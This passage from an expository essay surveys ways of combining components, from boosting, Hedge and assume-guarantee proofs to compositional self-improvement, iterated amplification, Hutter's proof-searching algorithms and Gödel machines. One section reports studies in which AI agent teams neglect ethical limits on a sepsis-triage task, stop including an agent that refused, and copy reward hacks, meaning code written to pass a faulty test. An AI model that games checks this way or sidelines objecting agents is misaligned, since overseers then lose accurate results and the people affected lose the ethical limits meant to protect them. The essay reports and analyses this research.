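4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for *T* rounds. The final rule is a weighted vote, in which each rule's vote counts for ln(1/β), so that more accurate rules count for more.

Suppose there are ten examples with a weight of 0.1 each, and the first rule gets four wrong. Its error is 0.4 and β is 2/3. The six examples it got right drop to a weight of about 0.067 each, or 0.4 altogether. The four it got wrong stay at 0.1 each, which also adds up to 0.4. The first rule is now exactly as good as a coin toss on the reweighted examples, so the weak learner has to find a different rule to beat chance in the next round.

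The bound follows from tracking the weights. Suppose that every rule beats chance by γ = 0.1, so that its error is always 0.4. Each round then shrinks the total weight to 0.8 of what it was, as in the example. If the final vote gets an example wrong, at least half the rules must have got it wrong. That example lost a third of its weight in at most half of the rounds, so it still has at least (2/3)<sup>*T*/2</sup>, or about 0.816<sup>*T*</sup>, of its original weight. The examples that the vote gets wrong cannot together outweigh the total, so their share of the training set is at most (0.8/0.816)<sup>*T*</sup>, or about 0.98<sup>*T*</sup>. In general, the training error is at most

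exp(−2γ²*T*).

With γ = 0.1 and *T* = 500, this bound is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005. On a training set of 20,000 examples, that is less than one mistake, so the final vote must get every example right. Two hundred or two thousand voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time would have no such guarantee unless their errors were independent.

The weak learner has to beat chance on every reweighting that the procedure generates, which is a much stronger demand than being right 60 per cent of the time on the original examples. In later rounds the weight shifts to the examples that earlier rules got wrong. Suppose the training set contains the same photograph twice, labelled "cat" once and "dog" once. If the weight ever concentrates equally on those two copies, no rule can beat chance. The bound implies that if the weak learner keeps its margin over chance for enough rounds, some weighted vote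 of its rules fits the training set perfectly. Assuming that it can keep this margin therefore means assuming that the simple rules are jointly adequate to the task. Boosting also needs to be able to change the distribution of examples. Schapire reports that Kearns and Valiant had found a class of problems that are weakly learnable but not strongly learnable when the examples always come from one particular distribution.

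Nobody has to know γ beforehand, however. AdaBoost measures the error of each rule as it goes, and Freund and Schapire prove a bound that uses these measured errors. The bound is a certificate for the whole computed from certificates for the parts, and the parts can be opaque. Freund and Schapire expected the weak learner's errors to grow as the weights moved further from the original distribution, but the better rules still lower the bound when later ones are poor.

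The certificate covers only the training set, whose error anyone could have measured directly. For new examples, Freund and Schapire rely on a general theorem based on the VC dimension of a class of rules, the largest number of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way. Even if the basic rules come from a very simple class with VC dimension 2, Freund and Schapire's bound on the VC dimension for a vote of 500 such rules is about 31,000. The theorem would then require over 500 million examples to guarantee that the error on new examples is within five percentage points of the training error. In practice boosting did much better. In *Boosting the margin*, Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1997) described a surprising finding, seen repeatedly, that error on test examples usually does not rise as the vote grows very large. Experiments therefore showed that boosting worked on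 new examples before the original theory could explain why.

### Following the best of a thousand experts

Sometimes the components do not improve and nobody can retrain them. A user may have a thousand forecasting programs from different suppliers, each of them opaque, and no idea which to trust. Hedge, the other algorithm in Freund and Schapire's paper, handles this case. In each round it divides its trust among *N* experts in proportion to their weights. Each expert then incurs a loss between 0 and 1, and Hedge incurs the weighted average. *MetaCURL* (2024), a paper on learning in changing environments, gives the update in its usual form. Apart from a rescaling that keeps the weights adding up to 1, it is

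*w*<sub>*i*</sub> ← *w*<sub>*i*</sub> · exp(−η ℓ<sub>*i*</sub>),

where ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> is the loss of expert *i* in that round and η is a learning rate that sets how fast trust drains away. AdaBoost applies the same idea the other way round. The training examples take the place of the experts, and they gain relative weight by being hard.

Regret is the extra loss that Hedge suffers compared with the best single expert in hindsight. After *T* rounds it is at most

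(ln *N*)/η + *T*η/8.

The proof again tracks the total weight. The total can never fall below the weight of the best expert, which shrinks only as fast as that expert's losses accumulate. Meanwhile, every loss that Hedge itself suffers pulls the total down. Hedge therefore cannot lose much more than the best expert does, or the total would sink below one of its own parts. The first term of the bound is the cost of starting out without knowing whom to trust, and the second is the cost of reacting to each round's luck. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln *N*/*T*), which makes the two equal and gives

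regret ≤ √((*T*/2) ln *N*).

For 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.074, each term is about 93, and the regret is at most 186, or less than 0.02 per round. With a million experts, the bound rises only to 263. Freund and Schapire's original, looser bound gives about 379 for 1,000 experts. Not knowing the number of rounds in advance worsens the constant only modestly. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010), a short note, proves a bound of √(*T* ln *N*) for a learning rate that falls over time, which is 263 for 1,000 experts.

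The guarantee holds however the experts work, whether or not their errors are independent, and wherever the losses come from. It holds even if an adversary who knows the algorithm chooses the losses after seeing how Hedge has weighted the experts. This makes it the most permissive theorem available for building with opaque components. But like Russell and Subramanian's bound for the mail sorter, it only guarantees a result close to the best available, which here is the best expert's. If the best of the thousand experts loses 4,000 over the 10,000 rounds, Hedge will lose at most 4,186.

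The whole can still have a better worst case than any of its parts. Suppose three experts play rock, paper, scissors, and one always plays rock, one always paper and one always scissors. Each could lose all 10,000 rounds to an opponent who noticed. But whatever the opponent plays, the three experts' losses average one half per round (counting a tie as half a loss), so the best of them has a total loss of at most 5,000. Hedge, which mixes the three, therefore has an expected loss of at most 5,074, about half the worst case for any single expert, even if it starts without the rules and the opponent knows exactly how it works.

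Two conditions limit the use of the theorem. First, the losses must have a known upper limit. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates the bound for losses of up to *L*, and it grows in proportion to *L* if the learning rate is adjusted to match. If an ordinary mistake causes a loss of at most 1 but a disaster causes a loss of 1,000, the bound for the thousand experts becomes 186,000, which is enough to allow 186 disasters. Second, the comparison uses the rounds as they actually occurred. Two chess coaches may each have a winning plan, but a player who switches between them from move to move may carry out neither. Low regret on the individual moves doesn't show that the player did as well as they would have by following one coach throughout.

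### Assumptions and guarantees

In the theorems so far, every component works on the same question, but most engineered systems have parts with different jobs. In software verification, the standard method for such systems is assume-guarantee reasoning. Each component's specification consists of an assumption *E* about its surroundings and a guarantee *M* that the component meets as long as *E* holds. The merging part of Drămnesc and colleagues' sorting routine fits this form. Its assumption is that it receives two sorted lists, and its guarantee is that it returns one sorted list.

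Checking components separately can make it practical to verify a large system. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) point out that checking a system of concurrent processes directly usually fails because the number of states grows too quickly. Ten components with a thousand states each have 10³⁰ joint states, but only 10,000 states need checking if the components can be examined one at a time.

The splitter in the sorting routine can keep its guarantee without relying on the merger's, but components that run side by side may each rely on the other's. In *Composing Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport (1993) explain that engineers would like to infer that the whole keeps its guarantee when three conditions hold. The components' guarantees must together imply the guarantee of the whole, each component's assumption must hold if the outside world behaves correctly and the components keep their guarantees,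 and each component must be proven to keep its guarantee under its assumption. Abadi and Lamport add that this reasoning is circular and not always valid.

Suppose two robots share a corridor, and each guarantees that it will never exceed walking pace, assuming the other never does. If both start at rest, neither can ever speed. Speeding would require a first violation, but until that moment both robots would have stayed within the limit, so both guarantees would still apply. Now suppose the robots meet at a door, and each guarantees that it will eventually go through, assuming the other eventually does. Both could wait forever and still meet their specifications, because each robot's assumption would be false.

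The speed limit is a safety property, meaning that any failure occurs at a definite moment. Going through the door eventually is a liveness property, and no finite wait proves that it has failed. *A Logical View of Composition* explains that the circular rule is unsound in general but sound for safety properties under some additional hypotheses. If a specification has the plain form "*E* implies *M*", a component can break its guarantee *M* first and be excused if its surroundings later violate the assumption *E*. Abadi and Lamport, in *Conjoining Specifications* (1995), instead require *M* to stay true for at least one step longer than *E*, as the argument about a first violation needs.

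This difference matters for a theory of provably smart parts because competence is often a matter of liveness, such as eventually finding the answer or delivering the parcel, rather than safety, such as never hitting anyone. Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property, since a missed deadline is a definite failure. But then the designer has to decide which robot goes through the door first, and each robot needs a proof that it will get through in time, relying only on what the other has done so far. The circular rule is therefore most helpful for proving that a system does no harm.

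When the method works, each proof needs only a small fact about the other component. *Decomposing Specifications of Concurrent Systems* gives an example in which one process controls a number *a* and another controls a number *b*. Neither process changes its number while the other number is larger. Euclid's method for finding a greatest common divisor fits this pattern. Starting with *a* at 12 and *b* at 18, the second process subtracts 12 from 18 to get 6, then the first subtracts 6 from 12, and both stop at 6. The proof that the first process is correct needs only the fact that *b* doesn't change while *a* is larger, so everything else about the second process can remain hidden or change.

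Finding such small facts is the difficult part. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998), in *You assume, we guarantee*, tried the method on large verification problems and found that success depended on constructing suitable abstract versions of the surrounding modules, which took human judgement. Leslie Lamport, who did much to create the field, subtitled his paper *Composition* "A Way to Make Proofs Harder". There are also limits in principle. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (2000) shows that several sound circular rules are incomplete, meaning they cannot prove some true facts about a combined system, and presents a new rule that is both sound and complete. Maier (2003), in *Compositional circular assume-guarantee rules cannot be sound and complete*, proved that no rule in the class he considered can be both, so the earlier rule must fall outside that class.

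### Which results add competence

Majority voting, multiplexing and boosting can all make the whole more accurate than any of its parts, but in each case the parts and the whole do the same task. Jurors and juries both judge guilt, and a boosted classifier labels the same examples as the rules it combines. These theorems would not help with Komponisto's thousand narrow modules, because a chess program and a booking program don't answer a common question, so there are no answers to combine by vote.

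Hedge and assume-guarantee reasoning preserve competence. Hedge does nearly as well as its best expert on the losses that actually occur. An assume-guarantee proof extends the parts' guarantees to the whole, and it is the only one of these methods that readily covers an ability none of the parts has, as in the sorting routine. But that ability came from the people who designed the arrangement and worked out what to prove about it. The theorems that yield improvement automatically do so only within a single task.

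Wilson's claim that a system of rational components "is still rational" requires only that combining the components preserves their rationality, and these results support it for components with clear specifications. The third premise is stronger because it requires the system to produce better components than it started with. Boosting comes closest, but its weak learner is no better after 500 rounds than at the start.

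## What happens when AI systems are improved or assembled piece by piece?

A neural network that can solve only short problems can help make training examples for longer ones. It answers the parts of a long problem, a fixed rule combines the answers, and the network learns to give the combined answer directly. It can then answer the parts of even longer problems. If this works, the component itself improves, as the third premise requires.

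In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when this works. They train a model on easy problems and then repeat four steps:

1. Take harder problems, each with a supplied way of splitting it, and let the model answer the subproblems.
2. Combine those answers with a composition rule to get a proposed answer to the whole problem.
3. Discard the examples that a filter rejects. The filter looks at the form of the problem or the answers, without knowing the correct solution.
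4. Train the model on the remaining examples, mixed with some easy ones so that it keeps its earlier skills.

The first experiments used three tasks that allowed control over every source of error. The models read and wrote one character at a time and had 14.2 million parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than a large language model has.

In the first task, the model is given a map drawn in text and must produce a route from start to goal. The first maps have a single room, and each round adds another room, up to thirteen. The rule joins the routes by inserting the moves along the corridors between rooms. The second task is addition, starting with numbers of three to seven digits and ending with numbers of 23 digits. The rule cuts both numbers into blocks, adds the matching blocks and writes the sums side by side, so 1133 + 2244 is split into 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77, which gives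 3377. In the third task, the model must find the longest run of one repeated symbol in a string. The strings grow from at most 10 symbols to 83. The rule finds the longest run in each half and keeps the longer one.

After the last round, the models solved on average 80.9 per cent of maps with 2 to 13 rooms, 93.7 per cent of sums with 8 to 23 digits, and 97.6 per cent of strings with 11 to 83 symbols. Shin and colleagues also trained the same starting models on their own direct answers to the same hard problems. By the end, those models solved no maps of more than one room and no sums of more than seven digits. On strings they reached 75.9 per cent, up from 59.8.

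### Where the combined answers go wrong

The method fails if the model is too weak at the start. A model that solved 99.4 per cent of single rooms ended with the 80.9 per cent just mentioned, but one that solved 79.9 per cent ended with only 19.4 per cent. In its first round, the weaker model got about 21 per cent of the rooms wrong. A two-room route is correct only if both halves are, so 38 per cent of its two-room training examples were wrong. In the last round, 77 per cent of its thirteen-room examples were wrong, compared with 5 per cent for the stronger model.

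Shin and colleagues prove a general bound. Let ε be the probability that at least one subproblem answer is wrong, and ξ the probability that the rule would give a wrong result even from correct answers. The share of wrong training examples, ρ, is then at most

ε + ξ.

The bound doesn't require errors to be independent, but how they overlap affects ε. Suppose a problem has ten parts and the model gets each part right 90 per cent of the time. If its mistakes always fall on the same problems, 90 per cent of the combined answers are right, but if no two mistakes fall on the same problem, every combined answer is wrong.

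A second theorem concerns the model that learns from these examples. On problems of the kind that pass the filter, its error is at most 2ρ, plus allowances for limited data and imperfect training. If 5 per cent of the examples are wrong, the error is at most 10 per cent plus these allowances. If that bound is below the old model's error, the successor is guaranteed to be better. This is a limited version of the third premise, covering one task at a time, and it assumes that a perfect solution is among those the training could find.

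The second kind of failure comes from the rule. Adding 1160 and 2245 in blocks gives 33 and 105, which the rule writes as 33105 instead of 3405 because it does not move the carry into the next block. Longer sums have more boundaries between blocks, so without a filter the share of correct examples at the newest lengths fell from 38 per cent in the first round to 3 per cent in the last. The final model averaged 33.5 per cent on sums of 8 to 23 digits. Nearly all the errors came from the rule, so better block sums would not have helped. Rejecting every sum with a carry across a boundary raised the average to 93.7 per cent. The resulting model could also solve sums with such carries, perhaps because it had learned to carry within blocks and applied this at other positions.

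Filtering did not fix the third task in the same way. When the halves 01111 and 11200 are joined, the rule gives a run of four 1s, but the string has six in a row. A filter can reject strings whose runs cross the middle, but then no training example contains a run longer than those in the original short strings. When Shin and colleagues tested runs that crossed the middle and were three symbols longer than any run in either half, accuracy was close to zero, with or without the filter. Average accuracy was still 97.6 per cent because such runs are rare. For the same reason, a model that never reports them is barely penalised in training, so further rounds of the same kind would not teach it to.

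### Programs, questions and rewards

The same pattern appeared in larger models on more practical tasks. Shin and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, to write text-processing commands in Bash, a language for controlling a computer. In Bash, a vertical bar passes one command's output to the next, so the rule only has to join the model's separate commands with vertical bars. The model trained on sequences of two to four commands and also improved on sequences of five and six. It scored 88 per cent on average across all these lengths, while a model trained on its own direct answers stayed at or below 11 per cent at every length.

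The researchers had trained the model on 30 of the 119 commands only individually, never in sequences. Accuracy fell to 73 per cent on test sequences that included one of these commands, and to 46 per cent on sequences made up entirely of them. The model still wrote the commands correctly when prompted for one at a time, so a network can be poor at combining parts even when it can produce each one correctly.

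Questions that need several facts were harder. To say when the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 died, a model must first identify King George III and then find the year of his death, 1820. If it identifies the wrong person, it will then look for the wrong person's year of death. In the first round, 45 per cent of the combined answers from the two-billion-parameter model were correct, compared with 65 per cent from a nine-billion-parameter version. After three rounds, models of three sizes were between 11 and 17 percentage points more accurate than models trained on direct answers.

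Imperfect examples can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning, in which it tries many answers and learns from those that earn a reward. On a task that applies five operations in turn to a string of letters, an unprepared model never produced a correct answer, so it earned no reward and learned nothing. Brief training on combined answers, only 77 per cent of them correct, was enough for the model to start learning, and it reached 19 per cent accuracy with half as much generated text. For short Python programs, the preparation roughly halved the resources needed to reach about 55 per cent accuracy.

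Shin and colleagues also tried leaving out the extra training. They gave the starting model the subproblems at test time and let the rule combine its answers:

| Task | Starting model, whole problem | Starting model, parts combined by the rule | Final model, whole problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps, 2–13 rooms | 0.0% | 88.6% | 80.9% |
| Sums, 8–23 digits | 0.0% | 23.2% | 93.7% |
| Longest run, 11–83 symbols | 59.8% | 87.9% | 97.6% |
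| Bash, 2–6 commands | 5.2% | 94.9% | 88.1% |

When the rule is always valid, as it is for maps and Bash, assembling the old model's answers worked better than using the improved model. Training worked better when the rule sometimes fails, because the network learned to handle those failures. A builder with a valid rule may therefore gain more from using it every time than from training a network to do without it, as long as someone can supply the split for each new problem.

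### A million steps without an error

Assembly at run time has its own difficulty because small error rates compound over many steps. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has about a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 steps without a mistake. For 1,000 steps, the chance is 0.004 per cent.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, avoided this problem by correcting errors at every step. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle needs 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, language models had to give the whole list of moves, and they failed almost every time beyond five or six disks.

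The new system, MAKER, makes a separate request to a language model for each move. The request contains the rules, a simple strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The reply must give the next move and the new position, both of which go into the next request. MAKER repeats each request until one answer has come up three more times than any other. If each reply has a 99 per cent chance of being right, a lead of three reduces the chance of accepting a wrong answer to about one in a million per move, even if all the wrong replies agree. That would give a 34 per cent chance of completing the puzzle without an error, and a lead of four would raise it to 99 per cent. Meyerson and colleagues used a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, which was accurate enough for a lead of three, and MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

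Von Neumann's majority organs could themselves misfire, so his error rate could not fall below a certain level. MAKER counts votes with ordinary software, so it has practically no such limit. Shared errors still limit what voting can achieve, as they do with jurors, and *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) finds the same for AI agents. Meyerson and colleagues found that very long or badly formatted replies tended to come from faulty reasoning, and that discarding them reduced the number of steps at which the first two votes were both wrong. Even so, one step took 18 votes to decide, for no apparent reason.

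Few tasks have everything this method needs. Someone must be able to split the task into steps so small that the right answer is more likely than any particular wrong one. Each step must depend only on a short description of the current state, and the system must be able to tell when two answers are the same. Splitting the task less finely would require many more replies. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, a reply that covered 500 steps would be entirely correct about once in 150 attempts, so the system would need hundreds of replies to find two that were right.

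Every request also included the strategy, which was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise, make the only legal move that doesn't involve it, and repeat. A short conventional program could follow it too. Meyerson and colleagues chose the puzzle to test execution separately from insight, and the run shows that unreliable components can carry out a very long plan that is already known. In a preliminary experiment, they also had agents work out for themselves how to split up multiplications of five- and six-digit numbers. With enough votes, the agents solved all the five-digit problems and about 95 per cent of the six-digit ones.

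### Iterated amplification

The idea of training on combined answers goes back to iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. The method is meant for tasks too large for one person to do or even judge, such as designing a city's transit system. A person, H, works with several copies of a model, X. H breaks a question into subquestions, the copies answer them, and H combines the answers. X then learns to predict the team's answers, and H repeats the process with the improved copies.

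At first X answers at random, so it learns only the simple answers that H can give alone. Once X can supply those answers, H can use them to answer slightly harder questions, which X then learns to answer too. H, the person, stays involved because nothing else defines a good answer. For the transit system, H has to weigh cost against convenience, and X is supposed to learn those judgements.

The 2018 experiments tested the training loop on five small computational problems, with a hand-written program in place of the person. One problem is to find where one of 64 items ends up after a given rearrangement is repeated many times. To find the item's position after 32 repetitions, the program queries X for its position after 16, then for where 16 more would take it from there. X learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on correct answers. Ordinary training took tens of millions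 of labelled examples, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question. Accuracy fell slightly with each extra level of splitting, because getting a harder question right depends on getting several easier ones right.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that these experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks. Their method relies on the assumption that a person coordinating several copies of X can do better than one copy. The improvement can be small. If a team is only 10 per cent better, X can learn from it, and the next team will use copies of the improved X. They cited human organisations, which often outperform individuals, as support for the assumption.

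### When teammates change an agent's behaviour

A team of AI agents can be better at a task than its members and still behave less ethically. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of language-model agents with single agents running the same model, on 12 tasks where business goals conflicted with ethics. In one task, the agents had to build software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where missing cases saves money. On average, the teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. Agents with a narrow piece of the work tended to overlook ethical limits that applied to the whole. When one agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on.

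*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) isolated one way this can happen. Reward hacking means passing an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass, and instructions not to write code aimed at particular tests. An agent could honestly submit a correct program that failed or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

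Seven per cent of the agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who had seen only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer marked all but one of 172 cheats as rejected, 34 per cent of the agents who then saw them cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced the spread of cheating much more before the system had accepted a cheat than afterwards.

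Most of these agents ran on a single model, gpt-5.6-luna, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Behavior also varied greatly between models. When Claude Opus 5.5 could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

The agents had the same weights and the same rule against cheating in teams as they did alone, but they received different input. A test of a lone agent therefore supports the guarantee "rarely cheats" only if the agent sees no accepted cheat, and any teammate can change that condition. Proofs about isolated agents have a similar limit. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows that agents that are each provably safe alone can be unsafe together.

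Unlike the two robots in the corridor, these agents are not guaranteed to avoid a first violation. A tester using the 7 per cent figure would expect about one cheat in a team of sixteen. But if the agents act independently at first, there is a 69 per cent chance that at least one cheats, and most of the others may copy that cheat if the automatic check accepts it. To predict what the team will do, the tester has to measure how each agent responds to the work its teammates might produce, including cheats.

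## Can a machine choose its own better parts by searching for proofs?

Instead of relying on tests, a machine could search for a proof that a new part is better than the old one, and install the part only if it found one. This would satisfy the third and fourth premises together, because the machine would improve itself and have a proof of every improvement. Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, computer scientists at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, designed machines of this kind in the early 2000s.

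Because checking a proof is mechanical, a computer can go through all strings of symbols in order of length and keep the valid proofs. If a statement has a proof, this search will eventually find it. The method needs no insight, but the number of strings doubles with every extra bit of length.

### A program that looks for faster programs

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, starts with a program that computes the right answers, perhaps very slowly. His algorithm takes an input *x* and runs three processes at once:

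1. The first process gets 10 per cent of the computing time and goes through all proofs. Some of them show that a program *p* gives the same output as the original program on every input, and never takes longer than a bound *t*. Whenever the process finds such a proof, it adds *p* and *t* to a list.
2. The second process also gets 10 per cent. It calculates each bound on the list for the input *x* and keeps track of the program with the lowest one.
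3. The third process gets 80 per cent. It runs the program with the lowest bound so far for 1 step, then starts again with a limit of 2 steps, then 4, then 8, changing to a better program whenever a new run begins. As soon as a run finishes, the algorithm outputs the result and stops.

The output is correct as long as the formal system proves only true statements, because the algorithm never runs anything except the original program and programs proved equivalent to it. For any program *p* with such a proof, the total running time is at most

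5 · *t*(*x*) + *d* · *s*(*x*) + *c*.

Here *t*(*x*) is the proved bound on the running time of *p*, and *s*(*x*) is the time needed to calculate that bound. The numbers *d* and *c* depend on *p* but not on the input.

The factor of 5 comes from the third process. Its last run may have a time limit of up to twice what *p* needs, and the earlier runs together take about as long as the last, for a total of four times *t*(*x*). Because the process has only 80 per cent of the computer, the total rises to five times *t*(*x*).

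The number *d* is 40 · 2<sup>*k*</sup>, where *k* is the combined length in bits of *p* and the program that calculates its bound. The second process divides its time among everything on the list, and it halves a program's share for each extra bit. If *k* is 100, *d* is about 5 × 10³¹. The size of *d* matters little on large enough inputs, because calculating a bound such as 2*n*³ takes far less time than running roughly *n*³ steps.

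The number *c* is the cost of finding the proof. If the proof is *L* bits long, there are almost 2<sup>*L*+1</sup> strings of that length or shorter, and checking each takes on the order of *L*² steps. The result is

*c* ≈ 40 · 2<sup>*L*+1</sup> · *L*².

The 40 is ten times four: ten because the first process has only a tenth of the computer, and four because a long run may be under way when the better program is found. For a proof of 1,000 bits, 2<sup>1001</sup> is about 2 × 10³⁰¹ and *L*² is a million, so *c* is nearly 10³⁰⁹ steps. A computer that had performed 10¹⁸ steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10³⁵. A proof of 1,000 bits is only 125 characters of ordinary text. Drămnesc and colleagues needed 55 steps to prove a single lemma about their sorting routine, so a proof about any program worth finding would be much longer than that.

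In theory, though, the result is strong. The algorithm can store its place in the list of proofs, so it incurs most of this overhead only once, however many inputs follow. Hutter's example is multiplying two square tables of numbers with *n* rows each. The schoolbook method takes about 2*n*³ steps, and a faster known method takes on the order of *n*<sup>2.81</sup>. Hutter did not know whether a method that takes on the order of *n*² log *n* steps exists. If one does, and has the required proofs, his algorithm takes at most five times as many steps on large tables, even though nobody has discovered that method.

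An older method, Levin search, runs all programs in parallel and checks their answers, so it works only for problems whose answers are quick to check. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains that Hutter's main idea was to search through proofs instead of programs. Manuel Blum showed that for some problems, there is always a faster program. Searching through proofs also gets round this theorem, because Hutter's algorithm competes only with programs that have proofs.

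Hutter also proved that a program with the same kind of speed guarantee can be close to the shortest possible for its task. His construction starts from the shortest program provably equivalent to the original and adds only a fixed number of instructions. The result can be both short and fast because it can find longer, faster programs while it runs. Its length is close to the minimum under a version of Kolmogorov complexity restricted to provably equivalent programs.

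A builder of provably smart components can use the algorithm only to make a component faster, not to change what it computes. Hutter notes that it doesn't help with poorly specified problems, which rules out conversation and most of what people mean by intelligence. He hoped better theorem provers would shrink the constants. He also mentioned a way of encoding proofs that can make them exponentially faster to check, and thought this might reduce the constants to their logarithms. It is hard to see how, because checking accounts for a factor of only about a million in the 1,000-bit example, and nearly all the rest comes from the number of strings.

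### Programs that never overrate themselves

Hutter's second design, for acting in an unknown world, approximates AIXI, the ideal agent that Yudkowsky appealed to on SL4. AIXI treats each possible explanation of what it observes as a program, and halves the program's weight for each extra bit of length. It chooses each action assuming that it will keep choosing in the same way.

No computer can run AIXI, because no procedure can work out what all those programs will do. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, therefore proposed AIXI*tl*, which limits the competition to programs of at most *l* bits that use at most *t* steps per cycle. A cycle consists of one action and the observation and reward that follow. Each competing program is a complete agent, and in every cycle it outputs both an action and an estimate of the reward it would collect from then on. AIXI*tl* works as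 follows:

1. Write out every string of a chosen length, *P* bits, and keep those that are proofs that some program never overrates itself. This means that, whatever has happened so far, the program's estimate is no higher than its expected reward as AIXI would calculate it.
2. Collect the programs that these proofs are about, and discard any longer than *l* bits.
3. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs. If one has not finished after *t* steps, set its estimate to zero.
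4. Take the action that comes with the highest estimate, receive the next observation and reward, and return to step 3.

Without the proofs, the method would be useless. If an agent could earn at most 100 points in the time it had left, a program that always printed "100" as its estimate would win every cycle, even if the action it printed was nonsense.

The condition prevents programs from overestimating the points they would earn, but allows them to underestimate. Suppose that one program estimates 60 points and would really earn 70, while another estimates 40 and would really earn 90. AIXI*tl* follows the first because its estimate is higher. A program that always estimates zero also meets the condition, however foolishly it acts. The certificates therefore don't directly guarantee competence. AIXI*tl* favors competent programs by choosing the highest estimate, since a program that cannot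 overestimate can have a high estimate only if it would do well.

This is the nearest formal match to a society of provably honest components. Every member has a certificate, and the composition rule can be written in one line. Hedge, by contrast, learns from experience which components to trust and needs no certificates. But each member of this society is a whole agent that would act alone if it were in charge, and the members do not divide the work among themselves as a splitter and a merger do.

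The guarantee that no component overestimates its future reward doesn't extend to the whole agent, either. Hutter proves that AIXI*tl* is "effectively" at least as intelligent as any program within the limits on length, time and proof, but this comparison uses estimates of reward, not the rewards that the agents actually earn. AIXI*tl* always has the highest estimate because it adopts the highest one available.

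Each program's estimate also holds only if that program stays in control. Suppose that program A correctly estimates 60 points, so AIXI*tl* takes A's first action, which earns nothing yet but prepares for a large reward later. In the next cycle, A estimates only 10, although it could still earn 60. The rule allows such underestimates. Program B correctly estimates 20, so AIXI*tl* switches to B and ends up with 20, a third of A's original estimate, even though neither program overrated itself. Hutter raises the related problem that a program may be unable to continue a strategy that another has begun. He compares this to taking over someone else's game of chess, which is much harder than starting a new one. The chess coaches in the discussion of Hedge had the same difficulty.

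Each cycle takes on the order of 2<sup>*l*</sup> · *t* steps. If *l* is 100 bits, or about twelve characters, there are about 10³⁰ possible programs. Checking the proofs before the first cycle takes on the order of *P*² · 2<sup>*P*</sup> steps, which is about 10³⁰⁷ for proofs of 1,000 bits. Hutter expects *P* to be much larger than *l*, since each proof must at least describe the program it is about. He says a direct implementation is possible, at best, for toy problems. He grants that he seems to have moved the problem of AI to a different level, but he considers it progress to reduce the problem to a question of computing power, because this shows that it has a precise solution in principle.

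### The Gödel machine

In both of Hutter's designs, the part that searches for proofs never changes, so the machine can never speed up a slow search. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that can improve its proof searcher too. Schmidhuber named the design after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown how statements in a formal system can refer to themselves.

A Gödel machine starts with a solver, which can be any program that acts in the world, and a proof searcher. Both sit in memory that the machine can rewrite. The machine also has axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial software, the costs and rewards of what it does, the rules of probability, and whatever its designers assume about the environment. Finally, a utility function defines the goal, typically the expected sum of all rewards over the rest of the machine's life. The machine then works like this:

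1. Run the solver and the searcher side by side.
2. The searcher tries out programs that write proofs, and gives the shorter ones more time. Each of these programs can also write a new piece of software to take over the machine.
3. Whenever a proof ends in a statement of one particular form, which Schmidhuber calls a target theorem, prepare to switch. The statement is that handing control to the new software at a certain moment gives higher utility than continuing to search.
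4. If that moment has not yet passed, hand over control when it comes. The new software can then rewrite the solver, the searcher, the axioms and even the utility function.

The machine can change its utility function, but only after proving that the change is better by the old function, so it cannot simply rewrite the function to give itself a higher score.

Schmidhuber's main theorem is that every switch the machine makes is globally optimal. Given the utility function, and assuming the axioms are consistent, switching now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find something else. The proof is short because the target theorem is already this comparison. The utility of continuing to search accounts for everything the searcher might find later, so a proof that switching beats continuing also proves that, as *The New AI* puts it, no alternative is "worth waiting for".

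Suppose the searcher has found a rewrite that would bring the machine 500 points over the rest of its life. If the machine keeps searching, it has an even chance of finding a rewrite that would bring 900, and will otherwise end up with 200. Continuing is then worth 550 on average, so the target theorem, which states that switching now is better, is false, and a machine with true axioms cannot prove it. If the later rewrite would bring only 700, continuing is worth 450, so switching now is better, and the machine will switch if it finds a proof in time.

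### What "globally optimal" leaves open

The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever improve. It holds even if the searcher never finds a proof of a target theorem, in which case the machine never replaces its first solver.

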